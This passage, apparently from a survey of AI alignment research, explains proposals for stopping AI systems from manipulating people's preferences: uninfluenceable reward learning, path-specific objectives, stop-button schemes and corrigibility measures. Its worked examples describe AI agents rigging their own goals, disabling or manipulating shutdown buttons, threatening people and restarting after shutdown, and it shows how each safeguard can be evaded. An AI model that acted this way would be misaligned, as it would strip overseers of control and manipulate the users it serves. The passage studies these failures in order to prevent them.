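The researchers tested three ways of getting people to answer as the algorithm assumes they do, and compared each with an ordinary version of the task. Showing people the relevant score for each clip worked well, but this requires already knowing the reward function. Training people to use a particular rule also worked well in the game they trained on. In a new setting, the training failed for one of the rules, perhaps because the task was too tiring. Rewording the question helped only for some rules in some settings.

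The experiments measured which clips people said they preferred, in a game whose rules define what counts as good. Outside such a game, it would be hard to check that the training hadn't changed what people wanted. The result still complicates any plan to recover preferences by removing influence. Without the training, the researchers would have affected people's answers less, but an algorithm that assumed the wrong rule for how people choose would have learned less from those answers about what people wanted.

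## Learning from what the person would have said without the AI

An AI has less reason to steer people towards wants that are easier to satisfy if its goal depends on something it can't change, such as the answers they would have given if the AI had behaved differently. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) sets out what this requires. "Online" means that the AI learns its reward function and pursues it at the same time, as Alice's assistant does when it asks about her diet while ordering her dinner.

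### The child who asks a parent

Their main example is a child choosing whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, and the parent's answer decides the career. Doing well as a banker is easier, so the child will score 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

The child's rule for turning an answer into a goal is a reward-learning process, written ρ. Such a process takes the complete history h of what the AI has done and observed, and gives each candidate reward function R a probability, P(R | h, ρ). The designers choose ρ, but h includes the AI's own actions, so the AI may be able to affect what it "learns". Whether the child can influence its goal in this way depends on what it expects the parents to say.

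| What the child expects | What the choice of parent does | The process is |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor" | Nothing, since both would give the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Can change the answer but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the answer | Riggable |

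A process is riggable if the AI can shift the expected conclusion through its choice of policy. In the last row, the child isn't really learning anything, because choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing a career. A process is unriggable if the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it could arrive at is the same whatever the AI does, as in the second row, where the odds are even whichever parent the child asks.

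To be uninfluenceable, a process must depend only on facts about the world that the AI can't change, so that its actions can reveal the right reward function but never create it. Formally, there must be some rule η that gives probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment μ, such that for every history

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

where ξ stands for the AI's initial beliefs about its environment. The history now matters only as evidence about which environment the AI is in. This works in the first row, where the parents' shared opinion is a fact that the child can discover by asking either of them.

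No such rule exists for the second row. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right, so η would have to assign banking to that world. But if the child asks the father, it becomes equally certain about medicine, so η would have to assign medicine to the same world, and it can't assign both. The child's choice of parent therefore creates the goal in that world, even though the child can't predict which goal it will get.

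An AI can exploit this gap. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that if it plays white, it is rewarded when black wins, and vice versa. The two reward functions are still equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program will make the swap.

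*Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an earlier post on the same idea, describes an AI that can either wait for a human to choose between two reward functions or pick one itself at random. If the human is equally likely to choose either, picking at random doesn't change the odds and lets the AI start work sooner, but the AI learns nothing about the human. If Alice's assistant thought she was equally likely to ask for strict or relaxed meals, it could toss a coin instead of asking her and still satisfy the unriggable condition.

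Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected conclusions, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. But the facts this counterpart "learns" may look strange. In the second row, it assigns the world where both parents say "banker" a reward function of 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward, which makes the averages match even though no parent said anything like that.

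### Losing by every standard

A riggable process can lead an AI to do things that are bad under every reward function it is considering. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right.

| The child's choice | Score by the banker's standard | Score by the doctor's standard |
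|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by both standards. But a child who asks him ends up with the doctor's standard and scores 1, while a child who asks the mother ends up with the banker's and scores 9. So the child asks the mother, even though asking the father would score a point more by the same standard. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar result with real-time reward, where an AI does best by influencing someone who opposes the influence in every state of mind.

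Unriggable processes never cause a guaranteed loss of this kind. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for any riggable process, one can replace the reward functions and leave the rest of the process unchanged so that the AI accepts a guaranteed loss under every new reward function.

### The envelope

Armstrong and colleagues introduce their remedy with a thought experiment about an envelope. If we tell an AI to maximise the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what that function was. If we tell it to maximise whatever function will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own and put it there. We could instead tell it to maximise whatever function would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the AI on. It could still put its own function in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what the envelope would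 otherwise have contained.

The same method makes any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. The designers pick a default policy for the AI, π₀, and define

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

For each possible environment, this means working out which histories the default policy would have led to, applying the original learning process to each, and averaging the results. The AI's actual actions don't enter this calculation, so they can only help it find out which environment it is in.

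For Alice, the default policy might be an assistant that asks about her goals once a month and never comments on her health. The real assistant would aim to satisfy the goals she would have reported to the default one. If she would have kept asking the default assistant to refuse her fast food, the real assistant gains nothing by soothing her, because her new contentment doesn't change its target.

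*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares this with a more direct approach, in which the AI treats the person's intended reward function as fixed but hidden and the person's answers as evidence about it. The designers must then supply a model of how people with different reward functions would answer, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's planner. The usual assumption of noisy rationality may be wrong for people the AI has influenced. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that earlier work assumed a human policy that stays fixed over time, even when it tried to model human error more carefully.

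The counterfactual approach avoids this requirement if the AI can learn how people form and change their instructions, and if that process is the same under the default policy π₀ as it is in reality. Working out what Alice would have said is then an ordinary, though difficult, prediction problem. But the approach defines whatever she would have said as the right answer, so the designers now make their assumptions when they choose π₀ instead of when they model her errors.

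Everitt and colleagues also point out drawbacks of uninfluenceable learning. The AI may ignore a real change of mind. Suppose the real assistant recommends a good book about nutrition that the default assistant would never have mentioned. If Alice reads it and changes her instructions, the new instructions don't count. The method also stops the AI from choosing what it concludes, but the AI still has an incentive to gather information, and nothing restricts how it does so. It might interrogate someone by force to find out what they would have said.

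### What the gridworld measured

To see how these differences affect behaviour, Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents on a small grid. From the agent's starting point, money is one step north, a stethoscope is one step south, the father is one step west, and the mother is two steps east. Reaching the money scores 10 by the banker's standard, reaching the stethoscope scores 1 by the doctor's, and each step subtracts 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent gives each standard a weight of one half.

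They compared an ordinary learner, which adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, with a counterfactual learner. The counterfactual learner's default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so its target is whatever she would say. The researchers treated her answer as the correct one when scoring both. They ran the training 1,000 times for each setup, and the best policies had these values:

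| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Value it assigns to this | Value by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

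In the first case, both learners know what the mother would say. The ordinary learner still walks to her and back before taking the money, because it can adopt the banker's standard only by hearing her answer. The counterfactual learner goes straight to the money and saves four steps.

The second case is more worrying. The ordinary learner can predict that either parent would say "doctor", leaving it with a standard by which it can score at most 1. If it doesn't ask, half its weight stays on the banker's standard, and the money is worth half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step, so it avoids the question. If an assistant predicts that Alice would probably ask for a difficult diet, it could have the same reason never to raise the subject.

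In the third case, the ordinary learner asks the father because he is closer. Half the time the parents disagree, and by the mother's standard the learner then gets only the penalty for taking three steps. The counterfactual learner walks further to ask the mother, which lowers its value to 5.0, but it always gets the right answer.

The ordinary learner's 2.45 depends on the designers' decision that the mother is right. Nothing in the grid makes her a better authority than the father. If the designers had chosen a default policy of walking to him, the same trip would have been correct and worth the full 5.2. In the first case, the correct answer would then have been "doctor", and the ordinary learner's detour to the mother would have been worth −0.5.

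A default policy of doing nothing would have caused a different problem, because an agent that stands still asks neither parent. The counterfactual learner would then treat an even split between the two standards as the correct answer and pursue the money every time, just as the ordinary learner does when it avoids the question. So a default policy has to collect some information, and for a person this includes deciding who asks, when, and in what words. These details could change the target, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that training people and showing them extra information can change the preferences they report.

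How much the details of the counterfactual matter probably depends on the kind of preference. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one person argues that people already have many everyday wants when the AI starts, such as having a nice time or staying in control of their AI systems, but that most have no detailed preferences about the distant future until they have thought about it for a long time. Another commenter answers that such values are already implicit in how a person's brain works. A further reply is that everyday wants would be much the same under many counterfactuals, while more ambitious ones depend heavily on the details. If that is right, the method should work best for questions like whether Alice is enjoying her dinner, and worst where two reasonable default policies would lead her to different ideals. It is a separate question whether the AI should treat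 what she would have wanted without it as authoritative.

### Leaving out gains that come through the person

Keeping the target fixed doesn't remove every reason to influence people. A video recommender with a fixed goal, such as getting clicks, can still get more of them by changing its users' tastes.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for whether an AI can have an instrumental control incentive over something, such as a user's opinions. The test uses a diagram that includes the AI's decision and the score it is trying to maximise, with arrows from causes to effects. The AI can have the incentive only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision to the score through that thing. In the paper's example, the posts a recommender shows affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks. The recommender may therefore have an incentive to make users more emotional,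 if emotional users click more predictably.

One proposal is to replace actual clicks in the score with the clicks a separate model predicts the original user would make. The posts still affect the user's opinions, but changed opinions no longer affect the score. This works only if the model describes the original user. A model trained on ordinary viewing records might include the effects of earlier posts, so the proposal suggests modeling how people respond to each post on its own. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) makes the related point that we often can't determine a system's incentives from its objective alone, because they depend on the whole training setup.

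*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the idea to AIs that take many actions over time. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state that part should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Political beliefs are one example, since designers may have no right to decide which beliefs users should hold. Trying to write a better reward function for such things may be hopeless or wrong, so the paper's method removes the AI's incentive to change them.

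Write Z for the delicate part and U(a, Z) for the total score after action a. An ordinary AI maximises U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is how Z would develop after a. An AI with a path-specific objective maximises

U(a, Z_ā)

where Z_ā is how Z would have developed after a default action ā. Everything else responds to what the AI does, but the calculation treats the person's mind as if the AI had taken the default action. If Alice's assistant earns a commission on takeaway food, it would normally count the extra burgers she orders after it soothes her. With this objective, it counts only what an unsoothed Alice would order, so the soothing earns it nothing.

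Their first demonstration is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent scores 1 for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but a person is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and scores 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its score as if the person were still on the path, so pushing them doesn't raise its score, and the agent takes the long way.

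If the person has already fallen into the river, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues count this as an advantage, because an agent that refused would waste an opportunity it did nothing to create. However, the agent also takes the short way after pushing someone in by accident. When they gave it a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step, its average score rose from 1 to 1.43. Subtracting a penalty of 11 for every push reduced that average to 0.9.

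This is more troubling when Z is somebody's mind. In this example, the agent starts each new decision from the current value of Z. If an assistant with the same design accidentally made Alice care less about her health on Monday, it would take her reduced concern as its starting point on Tuesday. Many small accidents could greatly change what she cares about, even though the assistant never had an incentive to change it. Designers can instead hold Z at its original value, as Farquhar and colleagues do in one of their recommender tests, but that value describes the person less accurately as she changes for other reasons.

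They show that several earlier proposals are versions of the same method with different choices of Z and of the default. In Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual learning, Z is the AI's reward function and the default is a whole policy. Freezing a model of someone's preferences and using it from then on keeps Z at its current value.

### Influence without an incentive

One objection is that people care about an AI's effects as well as its reasons. Even without an incentive to soothe Alice, the assistant may still soothe her because reassurance is part of being friendly, or because the meals it recommends happen to come with cheerful descriptions. And since the calculation ignores effects on her mind, it gives the assistant no reason to avoid harmful ones.

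Farquhar and colleagues found this in their recommender simulation, in which users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Path-specific objectives slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, and they didn't noticeably reduce the accuracy of the recommendations. Some drift occurred even when the recommendations were random. An accurate recommender caused more drift than a random one because it kept showing people the topics they already liked. The simulation assumes that exposure increases interest, so it can't be used to estimate how quickly real preferences would drift, but it does show that a system can change preferences without an incentive to do so.

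So the method also needs what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, meaning that the AI's side effects must rarely be harmful. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people encounter influences in many directions, but they know of no way to prove it. Stability would fail, they note, if the content a user finds most interesting also radicalises them. A recommender optimised only to interest the user would then radicalise them as reliably as one optimised to radicalise. Carroll and colleagues consider such side effects the harder problem, because anyone who wants a particular influence can reward the system for it.

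Another difficulty, which Farquhar and colleagues credit to Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, arises when the delicate part is correlated with other things that affect the score. Suppose a reassuring article teaches Alice some facts about burgers and also makes her worry less. The assistant has to predict what she would order if she learned the facts but worried as much as before. If everyone who read the article both learned the facts and worried less, the data can't show which change led them to order burgers. If the assistant attributes the orders to the facts, it will predict that Alice would order just as many burgers if her worry stayed the same, and it will keep recommending the article. It then behaves as if it were trying to reduce her worry, even though its score no longer depends on her worry.

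For effects that unfold over several steps, Farquhar and colleagues report that designers can't identify the path-specific score from experiments alone, because no experiment can let an action change the rest of Alice's life while her mind develops as if the action hadn't happened. Designers need a simulation or extra assumptions. They also have to measure psychological states and make an ethical decision about which ones are delicate.

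Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, accepts that removing one incentive leaves others, and treats those that remain as an engineering problem. In his approach, an AI plans in an imagined world that its designers have deliberately made different from the real one, then carries out the same actions in reality. One example is an AI that makes paperclips and has a terminal where people can enter a new reward function. An ordinary planner could make 10 paperclips, or use the terminal to give itself a reward of 10 to the power of 10,000. Holtman's version plans in a world where the current reward function scores every future step, so later entries don't affect its reward. It gains nothing by tampering with them, so it makes the paperclips.

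This removes what Holtman calls a direct incentive, but indirect incentives remain. The terminal is made of metal that the AI could turn into paperclips, so Holtman suggests placing it far from the factory and supplying cheaper scrap metal nearby. The AI might also threaten people to make them produce more paperclips, and the threat would work better if the AI had first blocked access to its stop button. More generally, Holtman recommends several independent safeguards and says that no technology can provably remove all the risk.

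This approach works well for a terminal but less well for a mind. Designers can keep a factory away from a piece of equipment, but a recommender or chatbot can't do its job without affecting what people think about. The imagined world also creates problems. Holtman describes simulations in which people in that world attack the AI because their terminal doesn't work, which changes what the AI does in the real world. Similarly, an assistant that plans around an Alice whose mind it can't affect could misjudge how the real Alice will react.

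Holtman's design lets people change the goal while the AI is running, which is hard to combine with uninfluenceable learning. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to avoid rigging must therefore decide a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which the AI learns counterfactually but plans as if nobody will ever change its learning process, so it has no reason to resist when somebody does. Alice could then switch the assistant back to following her current instructions if it guessed wrongly what she would have said without it, but she could also do so because the assistant had soothed her.

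## Reasoning over the policies a human might have had

Uninfluenceable learning protects an AI's goal by basing it on what Alice would have told a default assistant. A designer can also score the real assistant against several hypothetical versions of Alice, each of which behaves in a set way whatever the assistant does. The assistant then gains nothing by trying to change her mind.

### A stop button with both cases fixed

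The clearest example concerns an AI's off switch. A well-designed AI should shut down when someone presses the switch, work competently until then, and not try to influence whether anyone presses it. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that show precisely why such an AI is hard to design. They suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to make someone press the switch or prevent them from pressing it, even when the agents must give something up to do so.

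*Stop button*, a 2021 post by the forum author tailcalled, proposes scoring the AI on two imagined cases at once. In case s, a human tries to press the button. In case f, no human tries. Let B be 1 if the button gets pressed and the AI shuts down, and 0 otherwise, and let V be whatever the AI was built to achieve. The AI then maximises

B_s + V_f

where B_s is the value of B in the first case and V_f is the value of V in the second. So the AI should shut down if people want it to, and do its job if they don't.

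Suppose the AI's work is worth 0.8 if it finishes and 0 if someone shuts it down first. If the AI doesn't influence people, there is a 30 per cent chance that they will try to press the shutdown button. The AI can reliably talk them out of pressing it or frighten them into pressing it, but doing either takes time and lowers the value of any work it completes to 0.75. The table compares tailcalled's rule with two simpler ones.

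| What the AI does | Only V counts | B counts if people really try to press, V if they don't | B_s + V_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves people and the button alone | 0.56 | 0.86 | **1.80** |
| Talks people out of pressing | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Frightens people into pressing | 0 | **1.00** | 1.75 |
| Disables the button | **0.80** | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Presses the button itself | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

An AI that cares only about its work disables the button. Under the second rule, which looks fairer, the AI frightens people into pressing the button because shutting down is worth more here than working. Under tailcalled's rule, persuasion only wastes time, because people try to press the button in case s and don't try in case f, no matter how reassuring or alarming the AI has been.

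To train such an AI, tailcalled suggests giving it separate models of the physical world and of people, and swapping in a different model of people for each case. The AI then behaves as though there were a fixed 50 per cent chance that it should stop. It treats people's attempts to press the button as evidence about whether it should stop, and it assumes that nothing it does can affect whether they want to press it.

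An earlier post, *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, intervenes on the button itself, a method with the odd flaw that the AI ignores useful evidence about whether someone will press it. Suppose a coin toss determines whether someone will press the button, and the AI should make paperclips if they will and staples if they won't. The AI ignores the coin because it provides no evidence about a button whose position the designer has imposed, even though it is excellent evidence about the real one. Tailcalled instead intervenes on what people want, which leaves the AI a reason to pay attention to them.

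The AI may pay too much attention to whether people want to press the button. *Stop button* predicts that it would build an elaborate system to detect this, and that it would want to keep people alive so they could press, possibly in conditions worse than death. The button might not stop other machines the AI has already set to work, and tailcalled adds in the comments that the AI could arrange to restart after shutting down. These problems come from how narrowly B defines a shutdown, and tailcalled hopes that a good measure of the AI's overall impact would deal with them.

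More important for manipulation, the rule covers only the wish to press the button. In one of tailcalled's scenarios, people trust the AI so much that they are about to destroy the button, and the AI persuades them to keep it. This raises the AI's score, because it couldn't shut down in case s without the button. The AI's argument is honest, but a dishonest argument that worked would have raised the score just as much. In another scenario, hostile aliens alter people's brains to make them want to press the button, and the AI presses it for them. The rule removes the AI's motive to create a wish to press the button, but it treats a wish that someone else created as genuine.

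Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued with tailcalled at length in the comments and eventually restated the proposal as an AI that is certain its behaviour can't affect people's desire to shut it down. He granted that such an AI would see no reason to deceive people about whether its purposes conflicted with theirs, and called this a worthwhile observation. But the certainty is misplaced, and he pointed out that anyone who knows this can win bets against the AI. tailcalled gave the example of someone offering the AI $100,000 to do something very unsafe, payable if nobody shuts it down. The AI would accept because it assumes its conduct won't alarm anybody.

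Soares also argued that the AI would have an incentive to find out quickly which case it was in. In reply, tailcalled conceded that the AI might pretend the button was about to become inaccessible so that anyone who wanted to press it would hurry, much as the countdown clock rushed Alice into ordering a burger. The AI can therefore still gain by controlling when people show what they want, even though it can't gain by changing what they want.

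### The meetup, and people who react

The same method could in principle cover much more than a button. In the comments on *Stop button*, tailcalled sketches a general version in which designers choose a range of possible human preferences and simulate people with each of them. They then judge the AI in each simulation by the preferences of the people in it. The AI would have to learn what people want by watching them, and could not alter what they want. But tailcalled doubts that anyone can infer values from behaviour, and therefore that this version would work, and prefers to apply the method to simple, concrete acts.

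Soares's objection made the general version look worse. In *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, a follow-up from December 2021, tailcalled restates the objection with an AI that orders food for a meetup. At the start of each training session, the designers secretly pick the food that people "should have", such as pizza or a vegetable stir-fry. The post calls this choice their "True Inner Preference". The simulated people mention at random moments that they want this food, giving random reasons, and the AI scores well if they get it. The AI learns to listen to them because their remarks are its only clue to the secret choice.

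At a real meetup, people often object right after the AI suggests something. Someone explains what is wrong with the beef just after the AI suggests beef chili. After this happens a few times, the best explanation is that people are reacting to the suggestions. But the AI learned to respect remarks because they came from a hidden preference that it couldn't affect. If its own suggestion produced the remark, the remark is no longer evidence about that preference, and the AI has no reason to act on it. An assistant trained this way might ignore Alice's "please stop ordering burgers" because she said it when a burger arrived.

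A rough calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a training session has 20 moments when an objection could come up. If the simulated people pick one at random, an objection has a 1 in 20 chance of coming straight after the suggestion it concerns. If they react to suggestions, it nearly always does. Each well-timed objection therefore multiplies the odds that people are reacting, rather than picking at random, by about 20, and five multiply them by about 3.2 million. An AI that began with odds of a million to one against people reacting would now put the odds at more than three to one in favor.

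At first, tailcalled expected training to prevent this. The AI would see so many people whose remarks had nothing to do with its behaviour that it would make an exception for them, even if it knew that people normally react. But training hardly ever tests the exception. Five well-timed objections in a row would occur by chance about once in 3.2 million attempts. An AI that stopped listening after five would therefore lose almost nothing in training, but it might stop listening on the first evening of a real meetup.

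This is much less of a problem for a stop button, because it involves a single decision. The AI shuts down at the first sign that someone wants it to, and stays off even if they change their mind. By then it has seen very little evidence that people react to it. The meetup AI has to keep responding, and every correction it accepts gives it more evidence that its training was unrealistic. The number of cases to train on also grows exponentially with the number of corrections. Twenty yes-or-no corrections can form more than a million patterns, so any realistic pattern will make up a tiny share of the training.

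Soares doubted that even the stop button was safe. Almost everything else the AI observes would respond to its actions in ordinary ways, and he expected a capable system to suspect that people's wish to stop it did too. The incentive to manipulate them would then return. He was wary of any scheme that depends on an AI never working out something true. But tailcalled thought the AI would have plenty of evidence that this one wish was an exception. They disagreed about how neural networks generalise, which neither had tested.

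### Attempts to repair it

The follow-up post considers scoring the AI on its worst-case performance instead of its average. Rare patterns of human behaviour would then matter as much as common ones. But the worst cases would probably be extreme and unhelpful, such as people who object to every kind of food, and an AI that prepared for them might be useless to everyone else.

Simulated people who don't react to the AI leave it unprepared for real ones. A more natural repair is to make them realistic, so that they object when the AI suggests beef. But the AI would then have some control over when they speak, and tailcalled rejects this because partial control seems too easy to exploit.

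Myopia might allow realistic reactions without rewarding the AI for causing them. The designers would record how people respond to the AI's current policy, then improve the policy as though those responses were fixed. If u(x, y) is how well policy x does with people reacting to policy y, the AI improves x while holding y at its current policy π.

This process may never settle. Suppose people tire of whatever they are given. If the AI brings pizza, they ask for curry. The designers hold that request fixed and train the AI to bring curry, after which people ask for pizza. To avoid endless switching, tailcalled considers maximising

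u(π, π) − max over p of u(p, π)

which is never above zero, and equals zero when no other policy would do better with people in their current mood. The post admits that this changes the problem, because the AI's effect on people now counts again. An AI that persuades everyone to want pizza and then brings pizza gets a perfect zero, since nothing else would suit them better. So the formula rewards the manipulation that myopia was supposed to make pointless.

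Later, tailcalled tried to be more realistic by asking how much control people would have in situations that might really arise, both when they want to stop the AI and when they don't. But this again makes the situations the AI considers depend on its own conduct. Suppose it plans to seize the button and very publicly cover the world in paperclips. To score that plan, it must imagine a world where nobody wants to stop it, and almost the only explanation would be an unrelated disaster, such as a black hole swallowing the Earth. The AI might then behave well only because it associates misbehaviour with black holes. As tailcalled recognised, this isn't sane reasoning, and a principled fix was still missing.

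### Counting the ways a person can change the AI

Alex Turner also considers the many policies a person might have, but uses them to measure an AI instead of training it. *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* asks how much difference the human's policy now makes to the AI's policy later. The measure is

max over p of I(π^H at time t; π^AI at time n)

where π^H is the human's policy, π^AI is the AI's policy, n is later than t, and p assigns probabilities to the policies the human could adopt. The starting situation and the AI's initial policy are held constant. I stands for mutual information, which is how much learning one thing tells us about another. It comes in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

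Suppose Alice could adopt any of four policies towards her meal assistant. The table shows how three different assistants would end up treating her.

| Alice's policy | Responsive assistant | Two-setting assistant | Soothing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insist on a strict diet | Strict | Strict | Relaxed |
| Ask for a moderate diet | Moderate | Strict | Relaxed |
| Ask for a relaxed diet | Relaxed | Relaxed | Relaxed |
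| Tell it to stop giving advice | Silent | Relaxed | Relaxed |
| Turner's measure | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

When each human policy leads to exactly one AI policy, the measure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of AI policies Alice can bring about. The responsive assistant can end up with four policies, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The two-setting assistant can end up with two, which gives 1 bit. The third assistant soothes Alice until she agrees to a relaxed diet, whatever she had planned, so her policy makes no difference and the measure is 0.

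Partial manipulation gives intermediate values. If the responsive assistant had a 50% chance of steering Alice into some fifth arrangement regardless of her plans, the measure would fall from 2 bits to 1.

In Turner's example, a human and an AI decide whether to paint a room red or blue. The AI can persuade the human, manipulate them with some chance of success, or force a colour. Persuasion changes the result if the human is only trying for a colour, but not if they are determined to have it. Since the human could always adopt the determined policy, persuasion doesn't lower the measure. Manipulation lowers it because it sometimes succeeds whatever the human's policy is. Force reduces it to its minimum.

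### The shoe test

In Turner's shoe test, manipulated shoppers all buy red shoes whatever their goals. If half the shoppers like red and half like blue, each purchase carries 1 bit of information about the shopper's taste after an honest conversation and none after a manipulative one.

Turner puts the same point in terms of what people can achieve. Manipulation makes it harder for people with many different goals to get what they want, but persuasion doesn't. We can apply this test without deciding which goal is the right one, by asking whether the result would still have varied with the person's goal.

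Still, people can behave identically without being manipulated. If an AI truthfully warns everyone that a building is on fire, they will all leave, whatever else they care about. Turner's second formulation handles this case, since leaving helps people achieve almost any goal. A salesman who adapts to the customer is harder to catch. He might tell customers who love red that he has one red pair left and those who love blue that he has one blue pair left, and charge both double. The colours still match what people like, so the test detects the manipulation only if we also compare prices.

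By this test, soothing Alice might even count as persuasion, if it would have worked only on a version of Alice who had always partly wanted a burger.

### Why a high score isn't enough

The measure counts the changes a person could make, regardless of whether they are good. An assistant that always does the opposite of what Alice asks still scores 2 bits, because each request produces a different result. Turner also points out that an AI could score highly by killing someone just before making the change they had requested.

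One commenter calls this the "Anna Karenina" issue. Suppose there are 10³⁰ good AI policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. A person who can choose only among the bad ones has about 166 bits of influence, while a person who can choose only among the good ones has about 100. The measure therefore rates the first person's situation higher. The commenter suggests giving more weight to changes people might want, and treating a policy as less accessible the harder it is for a person to find and switch to. These are sensible improvements, but the first requires some knowledge of what people want, which the original measure did not need.

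*tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* describes further problems that appear if an AI tries to maximise the measure. The AI could lock someone in a box with a computer that gives them full control over the AI once they enter a password. Because the measure takes the maximum over possible human policies, the policy of typing the right password counts even if the person doesn't know it. The AI could also make its obedience conditional on something nobody would do, such as entering a torture chamber. Or it could let people rewrite how it behaves in situations that will never arise, which raises the measure without interfering with what the AI does.

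Turner noticed a version of this last problem, in which an AI persuades someone to make only pointless changes. He argues that the problem disappears if the person can choose from every possible AI policy, because steering them towards pointless policies would then reduce the number of outcomes. That may be right mathematically, but nobody could choose from that many policies in practice.

### Whether manipulation needs a definition first

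In his painted room example, Turner includes manipulation as one of the AI's possible moves, along with its chance of overriding the human. tailcalled objects that a designer would first have to define manipulation and might leave something out, and prefers to hold the human's policy fixed instead. The AI then gains nothing from any form of manipulation, including forms no one has thought of.

Turner answers that he was proposing a measurement, not a solution, and he added a note to the post saying so. He considers the measure one part of what people mean by corrigibility and says it is definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimise.

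That answer is fair, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. A measurement also requires a model of which actions override people. If the model treats months of reassurance as ordinary conversation that Alice could ignore, the soothing assistant gets a high score. The stop-button rule avoids defining manipulation, but its designer must find the part of the AI's world model that represents "a human wants to press the button". This is a smaller task, since wanting to press a button is fairly concrete. Finding the part that represents "wants to be healthy" is much the same task as working out what Alice wants.

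In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. Potham and Harms hope that even an AI's drive to preserve itself would then serve those people.

Max Harms had earlier written a formula for this kind of power. It compares how well things turn out for a person when their actions express their values with how well they turn out when the actions come from some other set of values. If an AI gets someone to order pizza whatever they value, that person's power is zero, much as in the shoe test. Harms later withdrew the formula because it subtracts one imagined case from another, so an AI can raise its score by making the subtracted case terrible. It can do this by ruining things whenever a person's actions match their values, which they nearly always do in real life.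 Harms still favours the general aim, but this error supports Turner's warning about optimising such measures.

### Whether people's values depend on the AI's goals

Turner's measure tests whether the AI ends up different when the person is different. Stuart Armstrong, in *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, suggests testing the reverse, whether the person ends up different when the AI's goal is different. If an AI is honestly learning what people want, small changes in its initial goal shouldn't greatly affect what those people end up wanting.

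Suppose an assistant must maximise whichever goal Alice agrees to. It can score 6 if she agrees to eat salads and 10 if she agrees to eat burgers, so it steers her towards burgers. If every score for burgers is halved, the most it can get from them is 5, so it steers her towards salads instead. If Alice had a settled preference that the assistant couldn't change, halving the burger scores wouldn't affect which meals it served her. So if the change of scale affects what she ends up wanting, the assistant has been choosing her preferences.

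This test is attractive because designers can apply it without knowing what Alice originally wanted. They only need to run the AI with several versions of its goal, at least in simulation, and compare how people turn out. But some harmless influence would fail the test. For example, an AI built to teach the piano will probably leave more people loving the piano than one built to teach chess.

Armstrong found a worse problem, which is that the test would miss some manipulation. The AI might turn Alice into a "yes-man" who agrees to anything it suggests. An obedient Alice is useful for almost any goal, so the AI would create the same obedient Alice however its designers adjusted the scores. The test looks for sensitivity to those adjustments and would find none. Armstrong concludes that the idea fails for this reason.

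Turner's measure would do better in this case. If Alice will end up agreeing with the assistant whatever her policy is today, she has no influence on what it does later, and the measure is 0 bits. But the measure would miss an assistant that gave Alice a wide choice of trivial settings, so the two tests together still miss some cases.

### Finding the user first

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed a method that reads people's wants from what they did before the AI existed. It is called PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, describes how it works:

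1. The AI looks for its precursors, meaning any agents that could have prevented it from existing. To test a candidate, it asks whether there is some policy the candidate might have followed under which the AI would never have run.
2. It decides which precursor is the user.
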